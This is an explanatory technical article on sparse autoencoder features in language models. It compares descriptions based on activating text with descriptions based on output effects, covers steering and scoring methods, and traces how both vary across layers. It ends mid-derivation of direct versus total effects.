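# Explaining Sparse Dictionary Features by Their Inputs or by Their Effects, from Early to Late Layers

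## What is a dictionary feature, and why can it be explained in two ways?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction, with its strength at each point in a text, is a dictionary feature, or "feature". Researchers who study how language models work use features because many have a recognisable subject, such as construction materials or legal citations. One can describe a feature by the text that activates it (an input-centric description) or by how it changes the model's output (an output-centric description). The two descriptions often differ, and how well each does in tests varies between the first layers of a model and the last.

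### Tokens, layers and logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a string of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write the probability of a whole text $s$ as the product of these predictions:

$$p(s) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i})$$

To generate text, a program picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the string and runs the model again.

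The model starts by looking up a vector for each token in its embedding matrix, a table with one vector per vocabulary token. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers (12 in GPT-2 small, 26 in Gemma-2-2B, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 42 in Gemma-2-9B). Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP, which transforms each position on its own. Both parts add their output to the vector. The running sum is called the residual stream, and this way of looking at the models goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Every layer takes its input from the residual stream, which forms a direct path from the model's input to its output.

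Information moves only forward along the text. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that in "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal", the model cannot distinguish the two meanings at the word "bar", because the words that distinguish them come later. The stream's contents at a given position therefore depend on that token and the ones before it, and they affect predictions of later tokens.

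After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector $\mathbf{u}_t$ for each token $t$. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Since the residual stream is a sum, the logits are roughly a sum too. Teaching material from the Bau Lab uses this to break a prediction down into contributions from the model's components, ignoring the normalisation for the sake of intuition. Similarly, adding any vector $\mathbf{v}$ to the stream at the end raises the logit of token $t$ by about $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u}_t$.

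### The autoencoder

A language model's individual neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. As Liu and Deng (2026) summarise it in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features must share directions and overlap. An SAE is an attempt to separate these features, on the assumption that only a few are present at any one token.

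Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the model's activation vector at one layer and one token position. The SAE computes

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder, which produces a vector $\mathbf{z}$ with one entry per feature. The entry $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at that token. The second equation is the decoder, which computes an approximation of $\mathbf{x}$ from $\mathbf{z}$. The vector $\mathbf{z}$ is much longer than $\mathbf{x}$. For example, the GPT-2 dictionaries in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) have about 32,000 features for a residual stream of 768 dimensions.

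The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ to zero. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, $\sigma$ is the JumpReLU, which keeps a value if it reaches a threshold learned for that feature and otherwise returns zero. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_0,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, $\lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_0$ is the number of active features, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight sparsity gets against accuracy. There are other ways to enforce sparsity. *LangFIR* (2026) lists two: a penalty on the summed size of the activations (an $L_1$ penalty), and a rule that keeps only the $K$ largest activations and discards the rest (Top-K).

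### Reading and writing

Written out for a single feature, the equations show where the two kinds of explanation come from. Let $\mathbf{e}_i$ be the part of the encoder matrix that belongs to feature $i$, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ the corresponding part of the decoder matrix. With the JumpReLU,

$$z_i = \sigma(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_i z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

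The encoder direction $\mathbf{e}_i$ determines when the feature activates, and the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ determines what it then adds to the stream. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) calls these the "detection" and "representation" directions. Liu and Deng treat a feature as both vectors, whereas many researchers identify it with the decoder direction alone. They include both because reading from the stream and writing to it are separate operations, and either may be interpretable without the other.

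The training loss does not compare $\mathbf{e}_i$ with $\mathbf{d}_i$, and it can be useful for them to differ when features overlap. Suppose that two features write the overlapping directions $\mathbf{d}_1 = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{d}_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. If the encoder used $\mathbf{d}_1$ to detect the first feature, it would register 0.6 when only the second was present. The direction $(1, -0.75)$ avoids this because its dot product is 1 with $\mathbf{d}_1$ and 0 with $\mathbf{d}_2$. The best detector for the first feature therefore differs from the direction that the feature writes, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 between them. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that, in general, a detecting direction may reflect more than the signal of interest, so they use the decoder directions to represent the features.

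Liu and Deng measured the cosine between a feature's two directions. In the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, it averages about 0.8 per layer but drops to about 0.55 in early layers, an angle of nearly 57 degrees. In the corresponding SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, it is well below the Gemma values at every depth. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have a cosine near zero, so 0.8 is a close match.

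An SAE can also use the same weights for its encoder and decoder, so that each feature has only one direction. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, partly to remove the ambiguity over which direction to interpret. The two explanations of a feature can still differ, because the layers before the SAE determine which texts push the stream along that direction, while the layers after it, together with the unembedding matrix, determine how that push changes the output. To predict the next token, a model has to turn information about the input into a prediction somewhere in its layers. After "bidding", a likely next word is "war", so a feature that helps with this prediction may well be active on text about bidding and promote words about war.

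### When the two sides disagree

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about finance and competitive business. Amplifying it moved the model's output towards the concept of war. Someone who knew only the feature's inputs would wrongly expect amplifying it to produce text about commerce, while someone who knew only its effect might look for it in battlefield reports. Together, the inputs and the effect suggest that the feature represents war in a social or commercial setting, as in "trade war", "bidding war" or "culture war".

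Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) give further examples from Gemma-2-2B in *From Input to Output*. A feature in layer 12 responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. A feature in layer 24 responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone", so one label describes both its inputs and its effects. In layer 0, they found a feature that responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry", but they could not establish a connection between the two.

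To see how common such differences are, they built an AI agent that writes and revises a description of each side, and ran it on 250 features from five layers. For 215 of these, both descriptions passed their tests. The two sides differed in meaning for 70.7% of the 215 features. This includes 63.7% with related but distinct meanings, as with tourism and destinations, and 7.0% with no supported link. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had earlier compared descriptions of 100 Gemma Scope features by hand and called 41% of the pairs similar and 13% unrelated. In another 23%, the output side was a more general version of the input side, and in the last 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together.

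The share of features with the same meaning on both sides is between 29% and 41%, though the figures are not strictly comparable. One team could class a pair as "more general" where the other would count a shift in meaning, and a language model helped with the sorting in the 2026 study. Both teams also looked only at features whose descriptions had already passed tests on both sides, so the figures leave out every feature that the methods failed to describe.

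### Steering

To find out what a feature does to the output, researchers change its activation by hand while the model runs, which they call steering. In the version that Jørgensen and Hansen use, one first records the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. One then sets the activation of the chosen feature $f$ to a fixed value $\alpha$, runs the decoder, and adds the unexplained part back. Everything except the chosen feature cancels out, and the model continues from

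$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{steered}} = \mathbf{x} + (\alpha - z_f)\,\mathbf{d}_f.$$

Steering therefore adds a multiple of the decoder direction to the stream. Liu and Deng test what a feature contributes by setting $\alpha = 0$, which removes it. They also note a limit that follows from the formula. Steering changes what the feature writes to the stream, so it can confirm or refute claims about the feature's effects but not about which inputs activate it.

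Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, show that two features can respond very differently to this treatment. Their variant adds a multiple of the largest activation at that position to the feature's own activation. They had Gemma 2 continue "She saw a". At a suitable strength, a feature from layer 22 whose decoder direction points to the token "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl in a crowd with messy hair. When the strength was too high, the model repeated "hair". A feature from layer 8, which activates on the word "primary", had no useful effect at low or medium strength. At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if the preceding word had been "primary".

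The second result makes sense if the later layers treat the added direction as information about the text so far. They would then produce what usually follows "primary", the word that activates the feature. Someone who chose this feature for its activations, hoping to make the model output "primary", would have concluded that the feature did not work.

### Descriptions at scale

A model can have too many dictionary features for people to describe by hand. A Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma-2-9B of the size that Liu and Deng studied has 16,384 features, so one for each of the model's 42 layers makes about 688,000 features. Researchers therefore use language models to describe them, which is called automated interpretability. One model, the explainer, receives evidence about a feature and writes a short description. Researchers then test and score the description, often with the help of another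 model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trace this approach to 2023, when OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2.

From the start, descriptions of features were almost always based on text that activates the feature. Cunningham and colleagues worked out some features' effects on the logits by hand in case studies, but did not give this information to the model that wrote the descriptions. Liu and Deng object that such descriptions are correlational, because they record the contexts in which a feature appears but not what would change without it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that the descriptions depend on which texts are searched, and that people often want them for steering, where the feature's effect is what matters. Leaving out the effect matters less when the aim is to recognise a subject in a text, since knowing what activates the feature is enough for that.

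Descriptions of features can also be tested by inputs or by effects. An input-based test checks whether text written to fit the description activates the feature, and an output-based test checks whether the description matches the text the model generates when steered with the feature. A description can pass one test and fail the other, so how interpretable a feature is depends on the test chosen.

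A feature's depth in the model complicates the choice between the two kinds of explanation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested several methods, including VocabProj, which multiplies a feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix and describes the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. On the output-based test, its descriptions did worse in early layers and gradually improved in later ones. One possible reason is that early features mainly register what is in the text, while late ones push particular tokens into the output. But VocabProj also ignores the layers between the feature and the output when it computes the effect on the logits. This approximation is close near the end of the model but poor in layer 1 of 26, so an early feature could score low even if it has a describable effect that the method misses. Another method, TokenChange, accounts for the later layers by amplifying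 the feature in an actual run and recording which logits change.

What a table of scores by layer shows depends on whether the better kind of description really changes with depth, and whether that change comes from the features or from the tests. If it comes from the features, an early layer with poor output-centric scores contains little that a description of effects could capture. If it comes from the tests, a better method should raise those scores without any change to the model or the SAE.

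## How are features explained by the text that activates them, and how do the scores change with depth?

The usual way to describe a feature is to find the texts that activate it most strongly and have a language model summarise what they have in common. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this method MaxAct. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) set out its main steps for GPT-2 XL neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, and later researchers adapted them slightly for SAE features.

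### From a corpus to a description

First, a program runs the language model over a large collection of texts and applies the SAE's encoder to the activation vectors at one layer. This gives the activation $z_i(s,t)$ of feature $i$ at each token $t$ of each text $s$. The program then ranks the texts by the highest activation they contain,

$$m_i(s) = \max_t z_i(s,t),$$

and keeps those at the top. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise the OpenAI study for a university class. They report that Bills and colleagues searched 50,000 texts for each neuron and gave the explainer the top 20, having found that strongly activating examples helped it more than random ones.

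The strongest examples can also mislead. A feature for legal citations might reach its highest values in the judgments of one court, and an explainer that received only those might describe the feature as being about that court. One remedy is to add texts from lower in the ranking. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), who introduced JumpReLU SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*, gave the explainer texts that activate a feature to different degrees. They converted each activation to a whole number between 0 and 10. If 10 stands for a maximum of 40, for example, an activation of 12 becomes a 3.

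The prompt must also show the explainer where the feature is active in each text. SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs, does this by marking the activating token within its context. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) followed this procedure in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, with GPT-4o-mini as the explainer. From the marked examples, the explainer writes a short description, such as "words for building materials". Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that they needed to include a varied set of worked examples in the prompt to get consistent results.

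### Scoring the description

A description can sound convincing and still be wrong, so the last step is to test it on text. The three common scores differ in how much the description has to predict.

The simulation score, which Bills and colleagues introduced, requires the most. A second language model, the simulator, receives the description and a text, and predicts the activation at every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the predicted ones $\hat a_t$:

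$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

The correlation is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true values, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose a feature activates on "stop" only when the word follows "don't". In "Don't stop at the bus stop", with one token per word, the true activations might be 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0. A simulator given the description "the word stop" would predict 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 8. The correlation is 0.63, so the one wrong prediction lowers the score by more than a third.

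The score depends on the test texts. Atkinson and Feucht explain that neurons activate rarely, so a random sample of text may contain hardly any activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, computed on a mix of strongly activating and random texts. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested descriptions on the same texts that the explainer had used, but hid the true activations from the simulator. Their score measures how well a description summarises its examples more than how well it would predict activations on new text.

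Bills and colleagues also had a stricter version, which they called ablation scoring. They replaced a neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions while the model ran, and measured how far its next-token probabilities moved. With $p$ for the model's normal output, $p_{\text{sim}}$ for its output with simulated activations, and $p_{\text{mean}}$ for its output when the neuron stays at its average value, the score is

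$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{sim}},\, p)]}{\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{mean}},\, p)]},$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the difference between two probability distributions. A score of 0 means that the description is no better than the neuron's average as a stand-in for its activations. The test is expensive to run, and Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

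In detection, the scorer is again a language model. It receives the description and a shuffled set of passages, and identifies which passages activate the feature instead of making a prediction for each token. A test of the construction-materials feature from layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B might have 10 passages that activate it and 10 that do not. Given the description "words for building materials", the scorer might correctly select 9 of the first group and wrongly select 2 of the second. It would then have classified 9 + 8 = 17 of the 20 passages correctly, for a score of 85%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Its recall would be 90%, because it found 9 of the 10 activating passages, and its precision would be 82%, because 9 of the 11 passages it selected were right. The SAEBench version tests the description on passages that the explainer did not use.

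Fuzzing checks whether the description also fits the right words. Each passage has some tokens marked, either ones where the feature is active or ones where it is not, and the scorer has to say which passages are marked correctly. If the feature is active on "mortar" in "The builders left the mortar by the gate", a mark on "gate" would be wrong. The description "texts about building sites" could do well in detection and badly in fuzzing, because it identifies the passage but not the word.

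All three scores concern what activates the feature. None of them involves steering, as intervention scoring does.

### The first profile: neurons in GPT-2 XL

The earliest scores by layer are for neurons, not SAE features. Bills and colleagues described all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Atkinson and Feucht report that the simulation scores were generally low and fell with depth. The average was 0.147 in layer 10, less than a quarter of the way through the model. The top-and-random scores were more encouraging. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the study, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, that the method worked poorly on larger models, "possibly because later layers are harder to explain".

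Another experiment in the same study makes it hard to treat these averages as a measure of the layers themselves. The team looked for directions in the activation space that were easier to describe than single neurons. They began with a random direction $\mathbf{v}$, generated a description, and simulated its activations. Then they held the simulated values fixed and adjusted $\mathbf{v}$ to increase the correlation between $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ and those values, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the layer's activation vector. After several rounds in layer 10, the directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of the neurons from the original method.

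The layer therefore contained directions that the method could describe well, even though its neurons scored poorly. The team optimised those directions for the score, whereas SAE training takes no account of descriptions, so 0.718 is not an estimate of what an SAE would achieve. The result does show that a layer's average score depends heavily on which directions are explained. The fall in neuron scores could mean that later layers compute things that are harder to put into words, or that their neurons mix more unrelated things together. Only the first explanation would necessarily apply to a dictionary of features as well.

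### What happens with dictionary features

Some of the evidence on sparse dictionaries shows the same pattern. Atkinson and Feucht describe a study by researchers at Microsoft and their collaborators that tested "transformer factors", the features of an early sparse dictionary for the language model BERT. The researchers found the short phrases that activated each factor most, had a language model summarise them, and generated text that fit the summary. They then measured how much more strongly the factor activated on this text than on unrelated text, in standard deviations. The automatic descriptions beat human ones on this measure, but the scores got worse in later layers. The input-based evaluation of Gur-Arieh and colleagues tests descriptions in much the same way.

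Unlike GPT-2, BERT reads text in both directions and learns by filling in missing words. A shift towards predicting the next token therefore cannot explain a decline in BERT's scores, although its later layers may still be preparing another kind of output.

Cunningham and colleagues applied the OpenAI procedure to SAE features in Pythia-70M, a small six-layer model. The features scored higher than directions from other methods, such as independent component analysis, but their advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the last layer. The researchers suggested that SAEs might work less well there, or that later features might be more complex and best explained by their effect on the output. They could not distinguish these possibilities because their explainer was given no information about effects.

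Scores follow a different pattern in Gemma-2-9B, where they do not fall steadily with depth, at least between the three layers tested. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream, attention output and MLP output at layers 9, 20 and 31 of 42 (about 24%, 50% and 76% of the way through, counting from layer 0). They used three SAE designs and five or six levels of sparsity. Gemini Flash wrote descriptions and simulated activations for 1,000 features from each of 154 SAEs. The correlations appeared to be lowest at layer 20.

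This dip in the middle is weak evidence about the features, because the comparison by layer combines SAEs with very different sparsity and performance. Scores also varied so much within each group that the researchers warned against relying on the means. As a control, they ran the same procedure at layer 20 on an SAE with random weights, whose "features" are arbitrary projections of the residual stream. Its scores were much worse than those of trained SAEs, but their average was still clearly above zero. If arbitrary directions are easier to describe in some layers than in others, part of a difference between layers would exist even without training the SAEs. Testing this would require the same control at layers 9 and 31.

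Human judgement is a possible check on the automated scores. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had five people rate 405 features, 135 from each of the three layers, spread over three sites, three SAE designs and three levels of sparsity. Each rater saw examples from a feature's full range of activation and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it mostly had a single meaning. The team used the ratings to compare the SAE designs, which scored about equally. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) reproduced these human and automated results in *Gemma Scope*, when they released their SAEs, again with the three layers pooled. The pooled results support the claim that people and language models can make sense of many features, but don't show how this varies with depth.

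Bolik and colleagues cover a wider range of models: Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, GPT-2 small, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared features that switch off when a prompt becomes more specific with features that stay on and with a random sample. They computed detection scores for up to 100 features per group in each layer, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% depth. The groups had similar scores, and the researchers drew no conclusion about whether scores rise or fall with depth.

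The way features are selected could also make layers harder to compare. The procedure needs separate examples for writing and testing each description, so it discards any feature that has no activations left after its strongest ones are set aside. This removes the features that activate least often. If such features are more common in some layers, the remaining features represent those layers less well.

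Scores can change with depth, but the direction varies between these studies. Scores fall with depth for GPT-2 XL neurons and BERT factors, and the advantage of SAE features over other directions shrinks with depth in Pythia-70M. In Gemma-2-9B, the score seems to drop in the middle but recover by 76% depth. These results may not conflict, because the three Gemma layers leave out roughly the first and last quarters of the model and could miss a drop near the end like the one in Pythia-70M. The studies also used different scores. A correlation of 0.7 and a detection accuracy of 70% are on different scales, and a description can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

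### Descriptions that are too broad

One reason for such differences is that an explainer tends to choose a description that covers much more than its examples. Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao, a member of the team, with first noticing this and with discovering a "don't stop" neuron. In the "bus stop" example, all the feature's top texts contain "stop", so "the word stop" accurately describes what they share. The explainer can't tell from these texts that "stop" doesn't activate the feature in other contexts, because the search has left out every text where the feature is inactive.

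The test may miss the mistake as well. Suppose a detection test has 10 passages with "don't stop" and 10 random passages without the word "stop". The description "the word stop" then scores 100%, as does the correct one. If five of the random passages were about bus stops, the scorer would wrongly accept all five, and the same description would score 75% for the same feature. Recall would stay at 100%, but precision would fall to 67% because only 10 of the 15 accepted passages activate the feature. Bolik and colleagues used random non-activating passages, following the SAEBench procedure, so their scores can miss this kind of error.

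Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) set a stricter standard in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They treated each description as a claim that a neuron activates on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others, and counted errors of both kinds. By this standard, even the highest-confidence descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons from Bills and colleagues had high error rates. Atkinson and Feucht add that many of the best-scoring descriptions are extremely vague, which makes it hard to say what would count as an error.

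Broad descriptions affect the comparison of layers if late features depend more on context than early ones. Bolik and colleagues found some evidence that they do. They gave models short sentences such as "This is a shovel" and recorded which features were active on the noun. Then they added adjectives, as in "yellow shovel", and checked which of those features switched off. Across 200 series of sentences, with up to five adjectives each, between 20% and 60% of the noun's features typically switched off. The loss was smaller in early layers and levelled off at around 50% in deeper ones, even with a single adjective.

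So a description that only names the activating word, such as "the word shovel," is more often too broad in later layers than in early ones. It then has to include the surrounding words to be accurate. The features that switched off tended to have slightly lower detection scores than the ones that stayed active, but the difference was small compared with the spread within each group. The test could hardly have shown a larger difference, because its only negatives were random passages. A harder test might lower the scores of late features more than those of early features, in which case scores would fall with depth instead of staying flat.

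Another approach is to correct the description itself. OpenAI reported that scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on how the neuron responded to them. For the "don't stop" feature, a sentence about a bus stop would expose the error. *NeuronScope* (2026) extends this to neurons with several meanings, using several language-model agents to separate the patterns that activate a neuron. Across three open models, its descriptions had higher correlation scores than single-pass descriptions.

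### Features that anticipate the next token

A description can also fail because it is based on the wrong part of the text. Suppose a feature activates wherever the next word is likely to be "an". Its top examples might include "ate" before "an apple", "for" before "an hour" and "such" before "an idea". The marked words have little in common except the word that follows them, so a description based mainly on the marked words might be "common short words".

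The model had no access to the next word when it computed the activation, but the stored passage includes it. If the same word follows repeatedly, this suggests that the feature is active when the model predicts that word. Bills and colleagues also tried explanations based on the next token, alongside the usual ones. OpenAI also named the reliance on input text as a limitation of the study.

Some later explainers receive this information directly. In an example from Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features and their descriptions, the prompt lists the tokens that come right after the strongest activations. The marked words include "Brief", "Bad", "Met" and "Silence". The explainer combines these with the words that follow, as in "A Brief History of Time" and "The Silence of the Lambs", and identifies the beginnings of famous titles.

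EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, also gave its explainer the tokens that a feature promotes, computed from the model's weights. The explainer picks out notable tokens in the activating texts and looks for patterns, then lists the promoted tokens, and then writes the description. This method is not purely input-centric, since part of the evidence comes from the feature's effect. The improvement may still show up in an input-based score, because the scorer can check the passages for the words that the feature is supposed to anticipate.

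How much this matters at each depth depends on how common such features are there. If they are more common in late layers, an explainer that receives only activating text will do worse there, and scores will fall even if the features are no harder to describe. Broad descriptions can raise detection scores in late layers, because testing on random passages misses more of their errors there. These two effects can partly cancel out, so MaxAct scores may stay flat across layers even though the descriptions get worse with depth.

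## How are features explained by their effects, and why should depth matter?

An explainer can describe a feature from a list of the tokens the feature makes more or less likely, without seeing any text that activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed two ways to get this list. VocabProj calculates it from the model's weights, and TokenChange measures it by running the model with the feature amplified. The two lists can differ greatly for features in early layers, because VocabProj leaves out everything the later layers do.

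### VocabProj and the logit lens

VocabProj applies the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 to see what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. The logit lens passes that layer's activation vector directly through the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix $W_U$. As *U-Space* (2026) explains, this treats the remaining layers as the identity, a function that returns its input unchanged.

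The same calculation also works on an SAE's decoder weights, an idea Arad and colleagues credit to Bloom and Lin (2024). It then shows what one feature contributes rather than what the whole activation vector predicts. Arad and colleagues use the 20 highest-scoring tokens as the explanation, without turning them into a sentence.

In VocabProj, a language model writes that sentence. With $\mathbf{v}_f$ for the feature's decoder direction, the token scores are

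$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f).$$

The feature most promotes the tokens with the highest scores and most suppresses those with the lowest. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the normalisation divides a vector by its size and multiplies each dimension by a learned weight. The division scales all the scores by the same factor, so the length of the decoder direction does not affect the ranking, though the learned weights can change it.

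Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the top 50 and bottom 50 tokens and asked for one specific sentence about what the vector means or does. They told it to disregard any unrelated terms, symbols and programming jargon in the list. For one feature in layer 23 of Gemma-2-2B, the top tokens all related to games and players, and the description was "gaming, focusing on players, gameplay, and game mechanics". When they amplified this feature and had Gemma continue "I think", the output was about introducing a game in a way that is "not just a tutorial".

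The prompt leaves out which tokens the feature promotes and which it suppresses. A feature that makes words about war less likely could therefore get the same description as one that makes them more likely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored this difference for simplicity. An explainer instructed to find a specific theme and disregard noise may also report a theme when the list has none.

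Unlike MaxAct, VocabProj works for "dead" features, which no text in the search collection activates. The gaming feature was one of these. To see whether other dead features in Gemma-2-2B could activate, the team built about 1,600 prompts per feature from the output-centric methods' tokens and descriptions. At least one prompt activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9.1% of the MLP features. For 73% of the features that activated, a start-of-text marker and a single token were enough. With so many attempts per feature, random tokens would probably have activated some features too, so the result doesn't show how much the projection helped without that comparison. It does suggest that the tokens nearest to a decoder direction may also activate the feature.

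### Which weights to project

An SAE has two directions for each feature, and a language model has two matrices of token vectors, the embedding and the unembedding. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried all four combinations on a small sample that included 64 features from Llama-3.1-8B and 24 from GPT-2 small. The table shows the share of descriptions that passed the input-based test, with 95% confidence intervals.

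| Direction and matrix | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder, unembedding | 27% (17–39) | 29% (12–50) |
| Encoder, unembedding | 14% (6–25) | 25% (12–46) |
| Decoder, embedding | 20% (11–31) | 25% (8–46) |
| Encoder, embedding | 16% (8–27) | 21% (8–42) |

The decoder with the unembedding matrix did best in both models. It also beat the decoder with the embedding matrix in a larger test on 700 features, by 41% to 37% in Gemma-2-2B, 14% to 12% in Llama-3.1-8B and 20% to 13% in GPT-2 small. VocabProj therefore uses the decoder with the unembedding matrix.

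Using the decoder and the unembedding matrix makes sense in theory, since these weights are on the path from a feature to the output. The experiment adds little support, because all the intervals overlap and the winning combination's score for Llama fell from 27% to 14% when the sample grew. Gemma 2 and GPT-2 also use the same weights for embedding and unembedding, so in those models the two variants can differ only through details such as normalisation, or by chance.

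The test was also an odd choice, because it measured how well each variant predicts a feature's inputs, while VocabProj is meant to describe its effects. The encoder with the embedding matrix might do better in the first few layers, where the residual stream still consists largely of token embeddings, but the scores are averaged over all layers, which would hide this.

### TokenChange

To produce the list for TokenChange, a program passes 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each through the model and stores the logits at all 1,024 positions. It then repeats the run with the feature clamped, which means that its activation stays at a chosen value $m$. The score of token $t$ is the average change in its logit over all prompts $s$ and positions $i$:

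$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{1024}\sum_{s=1}^{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\left[\ell_t^{\,f=m}(s,i) - \ell_t(s,i)\right]$$

The explainer receives the 20 tokens at each end of this ranking.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues noticed that TokenChange's descriptions often resembled VocabProj's. For a feature in layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, MaxAct gave references to political events and milestones, while VocabProj gave units of time such as days, weeks and months, and TokenChange gave weeks and weekends, along with some programming terms. The descriptions can also agree in early layers. For a feature in layer 3, all three methods gave descriptions related to genres of stories or entertainment.

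One weakness of TokenChange is that it uses random prompts. If a feature is active mainly in legal citations, most of the 32 prompts will be about something else, and the model may respond differently there than in a citation. Liu and colleagues therefore intervene in texts that already activate the feature, by default at the token where it is most active, and keep the 30 largest changes in each direction. This shows what the feature does in its usual setting, but the result then depends on having found the right texts, a dependence that output-centric methods were meant to avoid.

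### What the methods cost

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimated the computation needed to describe every MLP feature in Gemma-2-2B. MaxAct would take $3.9\times10^{16}$ floating-point operations, assuming a search through 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens. VocabProj would take $2.8\times10^{14}$, about 140 times fewer, and TokenChange would take $9.9\times10^{13}$, about 390 times fewer. Searching a collection as large as The Pile, which better represents a model's training data, would widen the gap to seven or eight orders of magnitude.

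The estimate for VocabProj is plausible, since each feature takes a single matrix multiplication. The estimate for TokenChange looks much too low. The MaxAct search covers 3.2 million tokens, so 1/390 of its compute covers only about 8,200 tokens, or eight passes over the 32 prompts. But every feature needs its own clamped pass. At 1,024 tokens each, 3,125 clamped passes would take as much compute as the whole MaxAct search, and a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,384 features would need more than five times as many passes. Starting each clamped pass at the feature's own layer can save some of this compute, since nothing before that layer changes.

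MaxAct's search takes a lot of compute, but a single search covers all the features in all the layers. TokenChange takes little compute per feature, but features share only the unclamped run. TokenChange therefore takes much less compute than MaxAct for a few features, but can take more for a full dictionary. Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off with a different method that looks for activating tokens by testing the vocabulary in short prompts. Compared with a search of 4.7 million tokens, their method processed 87% fewer tokens for one feature and 86% more for 100 features.

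### Direct and total effects

Steering adds $a\,\mathbf{d}$ to the residual stream after layer $\ell$, where $\mathbf{d}$ is the feature's decoder direction and $a$ is the strength. If no layers followed, the logits would change by $W_U\,a\,\mathbf{d}$, ignoring the final normalisation. But later layers take the stream as input, so their outputs can change too.

Suppose that only one layer follows, and that it adds $g(\mathbf{h})$ when the stream contains $\mathbf{h}$. Steering then changes the final stream by

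$$a\,\mathbf{d} + \left[g(\mathbf{h} + a\,\mathbf{d}) - g(\mathbf{h})\right] \;\approx\; a\,(I + G)\,\mathbf{d}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $G$ is the Jacobian of $g$, a matrix that gives the layer's response to any small change in its input. With several later layers, the factors multiply:

$$J = (I + G_L)\cdots(I + G_{\ell+1}) = I + \sum_k G_k + \sum_{j>k} G_j G_k + \dots$$

The change in the logits is then approximately

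$$\Delta \approx W_U\,J\,a\,\mathbf{d}.$$

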